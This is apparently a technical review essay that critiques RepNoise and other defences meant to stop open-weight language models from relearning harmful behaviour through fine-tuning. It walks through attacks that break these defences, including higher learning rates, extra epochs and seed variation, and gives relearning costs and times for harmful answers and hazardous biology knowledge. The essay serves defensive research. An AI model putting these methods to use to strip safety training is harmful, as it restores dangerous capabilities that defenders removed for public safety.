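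In one example, the answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the unlearned model lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.299, and those from the model that never saw the facts lowered it by 1.299. Dividing the first by the second gives the new score, 0.23. At the same layer, the logit lens gave a score of 1, which means complete erasure. Over all the relevant layers, the logit lens gave 0.801 and the new score was 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the activations so that a fixed output head can't decode them, although the later layers of the original model still can.

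That example is an extreme case. Lee and colleagues tested how well each measure separates models that saw the facts from models that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the logit lens scored 0.927 and their own measure scored 0.971, so the logit lens is usually informative. But those models hadn't been trained to do badly on it, whereas RepNoise models are.

The even reduction can also be reversed. Rosati and colleagues eventually broke RepNoise with a learning rate almost four times the one that broke adversarial loss. The log-probabilities of harmful text then largely returned to those of an undefended model that had been attacked.

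### The freezing experiment

The strongest evidence that depth matters comes from an experiment in which Rosati and colleagues froze some layers' weights while applying the RepNoise defence. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples. The table gives the average harmfulness score after three of these attacks, which differ in the number of examples and the learning rate.

| Frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
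|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Nothing (ordinary RepNoise) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence works almost as well when the last third of the network is frozen, but fails completely when the first third is frozen. The number of frozen weights doesn't explain this, because the three blocks are about the same size and freezing the largest, layers 20–31, weakens the defence least.

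With layers 0–10 frozen, the model was more vulnerable to the weakest attack than a model with no defence (0.73 against 0.47). Elsewhere in the paper, extra safety training also raised the score after this attack, to 0.75. This may be because additional training on this kind of data makes a model easier to fine-tune unless something in the defence counteracts that effect.

The experiment shows which weights the defence has to change, but not where it removes information. When the experimenters froze layers 20–31, the inputs to those layers still changed because layers 0–19 were training. The late activations could therefore lose harmful information while the late weights stayed fixed, so the good result in that row doesn't mean that a defence can leave late activations intact.

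Freezing layers 0–10 is more informative about the depth argument. If the word embeddings also stay fixed, the activations in those layers don't change, and only the later layers can become noisy. This is the paper's closest example of a defence that adds noise to the late layers alone, and it failed against every attack in the table.

The version with frozen layers still differs from a defence built for late layers. As described, its loss averages over all the layers, including the frozen ones, and the logarithm in the ascent term divides the gradient by the average harmful loss. High losses at the frozen layers would therefore shrink the ascent term's gradient for the others. Rosati and colleagues also chose their settings for the version that trains every layer, and a defence built for late layers might do better with different settings.

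Freezing the last layer alone gave a score of 0.67 after the attack with 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20–31, which include it, gave 0.13. This is odd, because if RepNoise needed to change the last layer, the defence should also have failed with layers 20–31 frozen. The paper remarks on the high score but doesn't explain it.

Chance is a plausible explanation, because each row seems to come from a single defended model and RepNoise's resistance to strong attacks depends heavily on the random seed. The attack in the last column is a fairer test, because RepNoise with every layer trained resisted it under all three seeds that Rosati and colleagues tried, with scores no higher than 0.12. The scores of 0.56 and 0.72 with the middle and early layers frozen are far higher, so those two failures are probably not due to chance.

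The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. To work, RepNoise has to change early weights, and probably middle ones too, but it can apparently leave twelve of the 32 layers unchanged. The experiment also limits which layers the defender trains, whereas the depth argument is about an attacker who retrains only the last layers. A more direct test would let the attacker train only those layers and check whether RepNoise slows the attack more than a shallow defence does.

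### Forgetting at different depths

Research on unlearning provides some independent evidence, though it mostly concerns facts and image classes. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three language models of 7 to 9 billion weights so that they gave the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In some models, they trained only the MLPs that look up an athlete's sport. They found these MLPs by checking where probes could suddenly read the sport from the activations. In others, they trained the parts that tracing methods had identified as having the largest effect on the output. Both approaches changed the same number of weights.

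They then retrained each model on the correct answers for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers being tested, so a model that recovered them must still have had them stored in its weights. Models edited by output tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage.

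Probes gave similar evidence. The original sport could still be recovered almost perfectly from the early layers of the output-traced models, even though the models now gave the wrong one. The edits had mostly changed how the models extract a fact, which is what we would expect from a shallow defence if the depth argument is right.

Guo and colleagues' comparison of recovery rates comes from only one task, because in the others all the models recovered the answers too easily or hardly at all. They also measured how much the models recovered, not how many updates recovery took, and they replaced facts with false ones instead of adding noise.

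Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model writes and what it stores. One pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts restored the unlearned models' ability to write the answers, far faster than a model that had never seen the facts could learn them. The depth score hardly changed, which suggests that the facts had been in the inner layers all along. One of the unlearning methods they compared was RMU, which, like RepNoise, pushes activations towards random targets. In the configuration that did best on standard measures, RMU scored 0.667, below their suggested threshold of 0.77 for calling a fact erased.

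Other experiments restrict unlearning to particular layers. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers of a language model led to poor unlearning, even though the gradients there were large. The method in *KUDA* (2026) unlearns by shifting a model's representations. Choosing deeper layers did not reliably help, and the method worked best on the layers that store the target knowledge.

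Results from image classifiers look like counterexamples at first. *Unmerge* (2026) reports that when its method skipped the first 35 convolutional layers of the ResNet-50 network, the network still forgot the target images, and its accuracy on other images improved by 2 to 5 points. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), retraining only the last few layers could remove whole classes but failed to remove individual training images.

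Both results describe the network's behavior immediately after unlearning. According to the depth argument, late layers can produce convincing forgetting at release, but that forgetting won't survive fine-tuning. Testing that prediction requires measuring relearning.

### Two layers, four starting points

The two-weight model used earlier to illustrate reparameterization also shows how depth can affect relearning, and why empty activations at every layer aren't enough. X is again −1 or +1, and the harmful answer is Y = X. The early layer computes bX, and the late layer multiplies the result by a. Each update on the loss ½(ab − 1)² changes the weights by

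- a → a + (1 − ab)b
- b → b + (1 − ab)a

with a step size of 1. The table gives the number of updates needed to bring the loss below 0.1.

| Late weight a | Early weight b | Information in early layer | Information in late layer | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 update |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 update |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 7 updates |

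The top two rows come from the 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues, and the other two follow from the update rule. The top row is the simplest case of the depth argument, in which the defender has emptied only the late layer. The early layer still computes X, so the first update changes a from 0 to 1 and the model gives the harmful answer perfectly.

In the second row, both weights are zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero and training never starts. Here the deeper change does protect the model, but by blocking the gradients.

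The third row separates the two explanations. With b = 0, both layers output zero for every input, so neither contains any information, as in the second row. But the late weight is still 1, so the gradient can pass back through it to the early weight. One update changes b from 0 to 1, and the loss falls to zero.

The model in the last row takes seven times as long to relearn as the one in the third row, which is the opposite of the order that the information argument predicts. The third-row model has no information anywhere, while the last-row model has the full bit in both layers, because even a tiny activation reveals the sign of X.

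The example also suggests why freezing layers could ruin a defence. Suppose the defender starts from a working model with a = b = 1. If the defender freezes the early weight, the only way to make the output zero is to set a = 0, which gives the top row. If the defender freezes the late weight instead, the result is the third row. The defender can reach the second row only by changing both weights. The two weights play symmetrical roles, so the example doesn't explain why early layers mattered so much more than late ones in Llama-2-7b-chat.

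The protected point is also hard to reach by training. If the defender starts at a = b = 1 and minimizes the average squared output, ½(ab)², with a step size of 0.1, both weights take about 50,000 updates to fall to 0.01. An attacker who starts there with the same step size gets the harmful loss below 0.1 in about 50 updates.

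## Whether resistance rises as measured information falls

If low information makes relearning slow, models with less measurable harmful information should take longer to relearn harmful tasks. Testing this requires measuring both the information in a model's activations and the model's resistance to fine-tuning. The 2024 paper measures both in a few RepNoise models, using linear probes for the information, and the 2026 paper measures both in a small text classifier.

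### What a harmfulness probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what it can read from them. Rosati and colleagues ran 15,000 question-and-answer texts from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations over each text at every layer. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell harmful texts from harmless ones, using 80% of the texts for training and the other 3,000 for testing. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

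The probe therefore measures whether the activations reveal that a text is harmful. It does not measure the information that activations carry about the input, I(X;Z), which Theorem 1 is about, or the information they carry about the harmful answer, I(Z;Y), which the theorem's proof relies on. For example, suppose a model receives the prompts 00, 01, 10 and 11, each in a harmful and a harmless version, and the harmful answer is the first digit. The table compares two possible representations.

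| What the representation keeps | Probe accuracy | I(Z;Y) on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the prompt is harmful | 100% | 0 |
| Only the first digit | 50% | 1 bit |

A defender would want the model in the top row, which can recognize and refuse a harmful request but whose activations don't contain the information needed to answer it. RepNoise's retention loss trains the model to give safe answers to the same harmful questions, which rewards it for continuing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A successful defence could therefore leave probe accuracy high, and a fall in accuracy could mean the model has become worse at recognizing harmful requests.

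A probe may also rely on cues that accompany harm, such as the topic of a question. The 2024 paper acknowledges that critics have faulted probes for picking up such spurious correlations. The probe results are still useful because the paper offers them as evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information.

### Probe accuracy and resistance

In the main text of the 2024 paper, the probe was less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the undefended model or the one defended with adversarial loss (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²). But according to a footnote, this RepNoise model was an earlier one, trained with β = 4. The paper's main attack results come from a model with β = 0.001.

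An appendix reports the same probes with β = 0.001. Averaged over the layers, accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model (p = 0.065), or about nine more mistakes on 3,000 test texts. If accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.797, for example, and errors were equally common on harmful and harmless texts, the information in the probe's predictions about the label would fall from 0.278 bits to 0.272.

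The p-values are also limited evidence, because the ten seeds appear to vary the probe and not the defended model. A tiny p-value is good evidence that this particular model differs from the others, but it doesn't show that the difference is large or that a second run of RepNoise would produce it again.

Rosati and colleagues also report how the defence's resistance varies with β. Their attack, which uses 10,000 harmful examples and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, raises the undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.73.

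| β | Change in probe accuracy | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clear fall (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²) | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | Fall of 0.003 (p = 0.065) | 0.12 |

In the table, the setting that removed more information gave much less resistance. This appears to contradict the information account, but the comparison is uncertain because the two appendices behind the table are also inconsistent about which term β multiplies. The appendix on probes describes β = 0.001 as putting less weight on raising the harmful loss, which makes β the strength of the ascent term. The appendix with the attack scores describes β as controlling the amount of noise and α as the value for ascent.

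If β multiplies the same term in both experiments, the contradiction remains. But if each appendix describes its own experiment correctly, one model with β = 4 had a very strong ascent term and the other had a very strong noise term, so their results would not belong in the same row.

Nothing else in the paper shows whether they are the same model. The probed model appears in the footnote only as "an earlier RepNoise". Two other experiments, on toxic text and on fine-tuning a model to be absolutely obedient, used β = 4 with α = 2, whereas the main model used α = 1. The β values listed for the paper's hyperparameter search don't include 4, although the α values do.

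A gap between 0.12 and 0.65 in single runs could also come from the random seed alone. When Rosati and colleagues repeated this attack on models defended with three different seeds, the scores were 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77.

The β = 0.001 result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing two uncertain settings. Under the seed used for the main results, this model resisted the attack, yet the probe could distinguish harmful from harmless text almost as well as before the defence. Losing this kind of information therefore probably doesn't explain the model's resistance. The model may still have lost information about the harmful answers themselves, which the probe doesn't measure.

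### Harmful behaviour without a change in the probe

Rosati and colleagues also ran the probes after harmful fine-tuning. This attack did not improve probe accuracy for the undefended model or for the RepNoise model with β = 4. With β = 0.001, accuracy fell by a further 0.006 after the attack (p = 0.0004). They conclude that harmful fine-tuning uses information about harmfulness that a model already has rather than teaching it new information, and that it does not restore the information RepNoise removed.

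The first conclusion is reasonable for the undefended model, and it counts against using the probe to predict resistance. Fine-tuning can turn a model that refuses nearly everything into one that usually complies while the probe's accuracy stays about the same, so what the probe measures can't be what the attacker has to recover.

The conclusion about restored information is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report whether the attacks on the probed RepNoise models succeeded. If they failed, there was no relearning for the probe to detect. If they succeeded, the models relearned the behaviour without regaining the measured information, which would be further evidence that relearning doesn't depend on that information.

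Plots of the activations raise similar questions. Rosati and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. In the two-dimensional plot for the RepNoise model, harmful and harmless texts were still separate along one direction, but the harmful points were much less spread out than in the plots for the other models. The researchers take this as support for the idea that RepNoise reduced the quality of the harmful representations, since no projection revealed meaningful structure among them.

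PCA selects directions by their variance, which may have nothing to do with the harmful answer. Suppose two components of the activations vary widely for irrelevant reasons, with a standard deviation of 10, and a third is +1 or −1 depending on the answer. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show the first two and miss the third, from which a linear classifier could read the answer perfectly. The smaller spread is also weak evidence of removal, because dividing every activation by ten shrinks the spread tenfold without removing any information.

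The plots made after successful attacks are more informative, because they suggest that an attacker can recover harmful abilities without restoring the original arrangement of activations. When an attack broke the adversarial-loss defence, the activations largely returned to their arrangement in the undefended model. But when a stronger attack broke RepNoise, harmful and harmless activations collapsed onto a narrow shape unlike the original, even though the log-probabilities of harmful text had recovered. A defence that disrupts one arrangement may therefore leave others that the attacker can use.

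### Removing the noise term or the ascent term

If RepNoise works by lowering I(X;Z), the noise term should matter most, since it is the part of the loss meant to do this. Rosati and colleagues tested each term by training models without it. They label the two rows of results "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent", where "w/" must mean "without" rather than the usual "with". The caption describes removing the terms, and the text explains that noise without ascent left the model more vulnerable than having no defence, which fits only the "w/ ascent" row.

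The table uses this reading. The last row comes from the paper's main comparison of defences and is for a model that received only extra training to refuse harmful questions.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without the noise term | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
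| Without the ascent term | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Extra safety training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The ascent term clearly matters. Without it, the model failed to resist even the weakest attack, scoring 0.77 compared with the undefended model's 0.47. Seed variation probably doesn't explain this failure, since full RepNoise resisted a somewhat stronger attack with 1,000 examples under all three seeds.

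The evidence that the noise term helps is weaker. Removing it made no difference against the weakest attack. Against the strongest, removing it raised the score from 0.12 to 0.71, but full RepNoise scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two of its three seeds. The noise term may well help, but showing this would take several runs of each version.

Adding noise to more of the text didn't reliably help either. RepNoise normally skips the question, which the harmful and safe answers share. When Rosati and colleagues also applied the noise and ascent terms to the question, the scores after six attacks ranged from 0.00 to 0.74, and three were 0.67 or higher. If removing information about the prompt were enough to slow relearning, adding noise to the question should have increased resistance. They attribute the instability to conflicting training signals, because the model needs to understand the question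 to refuse it.

Training the defence for longer also weakened it. The model scored 0.12 against the strongest attack after one epoch (a single pass through the 10,000 training pairs) and 0.78 after two. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised the score to 0.74. More training on a loss that removes information should remove more of it, but nobody measured the information in these models. Both high scores also seem to come from single runs, and they are close to the scores of the two seeds that did badly with one epoch.

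### Are minimal representations easier to learn from?

Rosati and colleagues suggest why noise alone made the model more vulnerable. Noise that doesn't also make the representation less predictive of harmful answers might remove unnecessary information about the input, making the representation more minimal. They believe minimal representations are easier to learn from, and suggest that a second epoch of defence may fail for a similar reason.

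They cite *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) for the link between minimality and learning, but that paper uses "learnable" in a different sense. There, a task is learnable at a given λ if some representation achieves a lower value of the information bottleneck trade-off, I(X;Z) − λ · I(Z;Y), than one that ignores the input. In the earlier example with four prompts, keeping only the first digit gives 1 − λ and ignoring the input gives 0, so the task is learnable only when λ is above 1.

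The threshold is higher when the labels are noisy. Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on images of handwritten zeros and ones, then trained networks to tell the digits apart. The networks did no better than guessing when λ was below 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. This result describes which representation is best under a particular loss once training is finished. The threshold depends on the data and, in practice, on the model's capacity, but its definition doesn't include the starting weights or the number of updates, so it can't explain why one released model relearns faster than another on the same harmful data.

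Wu and colleagues themselves describe the ease of fine-tuning a trained network, which Achille and colleagues studied, as a substantially different question from their own. They also mention that training might reach useful solutions from a starting point with I(X;Z) above zero and I(Z;Y) at zero that it couldn't reach from I(X;Z) = 0. They didn't investigate this, but if it were true, extra information about the input would help the learner, which is the opposite of what the minimality explanation requires.

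The minimality explanation, under which lowering I(X;Z) can make the harmful task easier to learn, is also in tension with Theorem 1. According to the theorem, the starting weights with the lowest I(X;Z) are the hardest to train on harmful text.

Both can be true if the effect depends on which information is removed. In the four-prompt example, removing either digit lowers I(X;Z) by 1 bit, but removing the irrelevant digit doesn't hinder an attacker and leaves them with one less distraction.

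Saving the theory this way weakens it, because I(X;Z) is then a guide to resistance only if the defender can reduce it to zero, which gradual training almost certainly can't do. Without a measurement of I(Z;Y), the two ideas together can also account for any result, since we can credit resistance to the removal of harmful information and blame its absence on a more minimal representation. Rosati and colleagues don't report probes for the model trained without the ascent term or for the one trained for two epochs, so we can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right.

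A simpler explanation, that the noise term had little effect on its own, fits the ablation at least as well. Without the ascent term, only the noise term and the retention loss remain, and the retention loss is mostly training on refusals. The resulting scores (0.77, 0.76 and 0.74) are almost identical to those from extra safety training (0.75, 0.76 and 0.74). A weak effect would be unsurprising if the noise term's coefficient was 0.001, as the algorithm listing implies for the main settings.

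In the toxic-text experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained the defence for four epochs on 351 examples. After three attacks, the defended model's toxicity score was at most 0.07, while the undefended model's reached 0.74. This shows that extra epochs don't always make a model easier to attack. However, the experiment used a much smaller dataset and a different task, so it doesn't explain the failure with two epochs on BeaverTails.

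### Scrubbing a small BERT model

Rosati and colleagues tested this more directly in the 2026 paper by measuring information about the removed task itself. They used BERT-Tiny, a pretrained language model with two transformer layers, and the AG News articles described earlier.

1. They trained the model to sort articles into four topics.
2. They chose two topics, World and Business, as the capability to remove. The other two, Sports and Sci/Tech, were the capability to keep.
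3. They "scrubbed" the model for 1,000 updates. For each World or Business article, they pushed the activations at the embeddings and at both layers towards those of a randomly chosen article from the other topics. At the same time, they trained the model to keep sorting Sports and Sci/Tech correctly.
4. They fitted a new logistic classifier at each layer and estimated the usable information (what this kind of classifier can extract) about whether an article was World or Business.
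5. They retrained all the weights on World and Business with plain gradient descent at three learning rates. They recorded the fastest time to reach both 75% accuracy and a loss of 0.5 or less.

This loss targets information more directly than RepNoise's noise term, which can reach its minimum while the activations still identify the prompt. Because the target article is random, the scrub's average squared distance is smallest when every World or Business article produces the same activation. For instance, if a target activation is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, the best value is 1 for every article.

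| Model | Usable information at the embeddings, layer 1 and layer 2 (nats) | Accuracy on the removed topics | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four topics | 0.433, 0.449, 0.457 | 91.7% | 0 |
| Scrubbed | 0.178, 0.150, 0.115 | 53.4% | 252 ± 67 updates |
| Pretrained, never trained on the topics | Not reported | About 50% | 75 ± 5 updates |
| Random weights | 0.140, 0.139, 0.140 | 50.0% | More than 1,000 updates |

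A decoder could extract at most 0.693 nats, the entropy of two equally likely topics. Scrubbing reduced the final layer's usable information from about two thirds of this maximum to one sixth. That is slightly below the 0.140 nats in a network with random weights, whose activations still reflect which words an article contains. The scrubbed model nevertheless relearned in about a quarter of the random network's time or less, when the final-layer measurements implied that it would take at least as long. The exact ratio is unknown because the random network still hadn't reached the threshold when the experiment stopped at 1,000 updates.

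The scrubbed model had more usable information than the random network at the embeddings and the first layer. Averaged over the three places, the gap was 0.008 nats (0.148 versus 0.140), which seems far too small to explain a fourfold difference in relearning time. But the estimates come from logistic classifiers, so the scrubbed model may have kept information that those classifiers couldn't detect.

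The scrubbed model may also have relearned quickly because scrubbing left many general language features in place. The pretrained control had never been trained to sort the four topics, although its general pretraining may have included similar articles. It performed at chance on World and Business but learned them in about 75 updates. General language features can therefore make a task quick to learn even when a model can't yet perform it.

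The control also provides some support for scrubbing. The scrubbed model took more than three times as long to relearn the task as the control, a pretrained model that had never learned it, took to learn it, so scrubbing did more than return the model to its earlier state. This might still fit the information account if the pretrained model's activations contain more information about the topics than the scrubbed model's do, but the paper reports no estimate for the pretrained model. The scrubbed model also scored 96% on the topics the scrub was meant to keep, compared with 34% for the control, so part of the difference in relearning time may come from training on those topics.

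A measure based on the parameter Jacobian ranks the models by resistance to relearning better than final-layer information does. Rosati and colleagues computed the tangent kernel, which describes how weight updates change the outputs, for the difference between the World and Business outputs on 32 articles. The kernel's trace, which measures its overall size, was about 959,000 before scrubbing, 57,000 after scrubbing and 11,000 in the random network. By this measure, the scrubbed model's outputs were about five times as sensitive to its weights as the random network's, which is consistent with the scrubbed model relearning faster. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the trace describes only the start of the attack.

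They also changed the scrubbed model's weights without changing its outputs or activations, and this altered how fast it relearned, which a difference in information can't explain.

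## How long relearning takes in practice

RepNoise could slow relearning even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. The direct test is to attack defended models and measure how long the defence lasts. Results since 2024 have been much less favourable than those of the first trials.

### The original trials

In the 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. They trained for one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 pairs and tried three learning rates. They then gave each model 300 harmful questions that were not in the attack data and averaged a classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers. The table includes a network with random weights, which they attacked in the same way.

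| Model | 1,000 pairs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 pairs, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 pairs, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The undefended model and the RepNoise model both started at 0.05. The attacks raised the undefended model's score to between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model's to no more than 0.13. The results were similar when GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The undefended model scored 1.23 before the attack in the last column and 4.27 after it, while the RepNoise model scored 1.81 after the same attack.

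These scores measure how harmful a model is after a fixed amount of training, not how long it takes to become harmful. The paper gives a batch size of 8 for its experiments, so 1,000 pairs amount to 125 updates and 10,000 pairs to 1,250. An appendix on computing requirements gives a batch size of 4, which would double both figures. At the two higher learning rates, the undefended model was harmful within 125 updates, while the RepNoise model was still not harmful after 1,250. RepNoise therefore made relearning at least ten times slower in these runs.

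The defender had trained on the same pairs the attacker used, which is the best case for a defence. But RepNoise also worked when Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories of harm from the defence and attacked with 1,000 pairs from one of them. The scores were then at most 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. The defence failed on harmful questions from a different collection, where 100 examples and about 50 updates raised the score to 0.74.

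The model defended with RepNoise learned harmless tasks as well as the undefended model. The five tasks involved turning text into structured data, such as turning a description of a video game into a list of its properties. On the video game task, both models' scores for word overlap with the correct answer rose from about 0.2 to 0.83, and their final scores differed by no more than 0.01 on any task. If RepNoise had slowed all learning, as a lower learning rate does, it would probably have slowed learning on these tasks too. Harmless training did weaken the defence in one case. After the defended model had trained on a news dataset, an attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

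A low harmfulness score doesn't always mean a model still refuses, because the classifier also gives low scores to gibberish. In a wider sweep of learning rates, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 at two rates where the undefended model became harmful, but Rosati and colleagues mark its output as incoherent at both. They also tested RepNoise on Llama-2-13b-chat and four Qwen models, and no score after an attack was above 0.12. Many of the lowest scores again came from models whose output had become incoherent. An attacker can't use such a model, so this is a kind of resistance, but it isn't evidence that the model lacked harmful information.

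One result in an appendix seems to conflict with the information account. Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the original Llama-2-7b, which has had no safety training. This lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack. But after three of the attacks it scored 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74. RepNoise pushes harmful activations towards noise in both the chat model and the original, so if that were enough to slow relearning, both should have resisted the attacks. However, the settings may have suited the original model less well, and nobody measured how much information either model lost.

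### A network that had learned nothing

The network with random weights scored 0.00 before the attacks, 0.46 to 0.49 after 1,000 pairs and 0.82 to 0.86 after 10,000. No attack on the undefended chat model produced a score that high. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the random-weight network isn't a useful control, because a network trained on enough harmful text simply mimics it.

The comparison with a random network still helps explain why RepNoise works. The random network has no harmful capability to recover, yet after training on 10,000 pairs it scores at least 0.82, while the RepNoise model scores at most 0.13. Lacking a capability is not enough to keep the score low, so something else about the defended model must hold back the training, perhaps its remaining tendency to refuse or the shape of the loss around its weights.

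A transformer with random weights lacks knowledge stored in its weights, but its I(X;Z) is almost certainly as high as it can be. The control therefore doesn't show that models with low mutual information relearn quickly.

The network could have scored 0.86 without learning to give useful harmful advice. The classifier measures whether an answer looks harmful, and a network can learn the wording of 10,000 such answers without being able to work out a correct one. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, the attacked model had to sort articles correctly, and the random network hadn't reached the threshold after 1,000 updates. How quickly a network with nothing stored seems to "relearn" therefore depends on whether it can pass the test by imitation or needs knowledge.

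### Longer training, higher learning rates and other seeds

Rosati and colleagues looked for attacks that would break their own defence and found several. At the highest learning rate in the table, one pass through the 10,000 pairs failed but two succeeded, so relearning took between 1,250 and 2,500 updates. When they raised the learning rate almost fourfold, a single pass also succeeded, with a score of 0.74.

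The second attack needed no more updates than the ones that failed. According to the paper's estimate, one pass over 10,000 pairs takes 26 minutes and costs at most 1.40 Canadian dollars in rented computing, half the price of running the defence. The defence delays relearning tenfold at one learning rate, but an attacker can avoid most of that delay by trying a few others.

How well the defence works also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The table gives harmfulness scores for three RepNoise models that differ only in their seed.

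| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 pairs, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 pairs, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Under the strongest of these attacks, two of the three defended models became as harmful as an undefended one. The main results all use seed 42. Rosati and colleagues say they picked this seed at random and didn't optimize against it, but they apparently chose the other settings while using it, which could have made the method work better with that seed than with others. They also say they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the method is so sensitive.

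The paper is inconsistent about seed 17. In the text, the model withstands three passes at the highest of these learning rates, but in the table the same seed fails after one pass over 1,000 pairs. One of the three seeds failed if the text is right, and two if the table is. Either way, three runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. With two failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%.

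Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), an independent group, found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that researchers often don't test resistance to fine-tuning thoroughly enough. Later evaluations adopted some of the paper's improvements, such as shuffling the training data differently for each seed.

### Relearning hazardous biology

Rosati and colleagues ran one of those evaluations in their February 2026 paper on curvature control. They tested RepNoise and eight other training methods on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 questions until it got more than 60% of 255 other questions right or reached the limit of 510 updates.

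The table gives the average number of updates over three seeds for some of the methods. RMU is the unlearning method that Lee and colleagues also tested. ELM trains a model to erase a concept, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the unwanted material with ordinary training on the rest. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after an attack.

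| Model | Accuracy before the attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

RepNoise lasted 30 to 40 updates at every learning rate but the lowest. At the lowest rate, the model's accuracy never reached 60%, so the table lists the defence as unbroken. But after 510 updates accuracy had risen to 46.8%, close to the undefended model's 48.2% before any training, so the attack had undone most of the defence's effect.

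The undefended model also starts below 60%, so its relearning times show how much of each defended model's time is not due to the defence. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the undefended model needed 30 updates, and RepNoise added only ten. The experimenters seem to have checked accuracy every ten updates, so a gap of ten is a single check.

TAR and GradDiff lasted longer, but GradDiff's average of 223 updates is misleading because its standard deviation is 248. Runs of 80, 80 and 510 updates would give those figures, so one run probably reached the limit and the other two were much shorter. The four methods left out of the table took 23 to 73 updates at every learning rate except the lowest.

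These results don't favour the idea that removing information slows relearning. Models defended with RepNoise and RMU, the two methods in the table that randomize activations, relearned faster than the model defended with TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. Accuracy before the attack also didn't predict relearning speed well. The ELM model relearned faster than any other defended model in the table, even though it had the lowest initial accuracy, which might suggest the most thorough removal. Its accuracy was below chance, however, and a model that picks wrong answers more often than chance may still have the information needed to pick the right ones.

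The comparison is imperfect. Rosati and colleagues used defended models that other researchers had already trained and published, and the starting model is listed as Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an appendix but as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the table. Their test also measured knowledge, whereas the 2024 test measured willingness to answer harmful questions. But they report that the conclusion also holds when they attack RepNoise and TAR with BeaverTails. In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues note that existing defences have shown only limited resistance to attackers who adapt their fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known attacks can get past TAR and another defence without fine-tuning, though they didn't test RepNoise.

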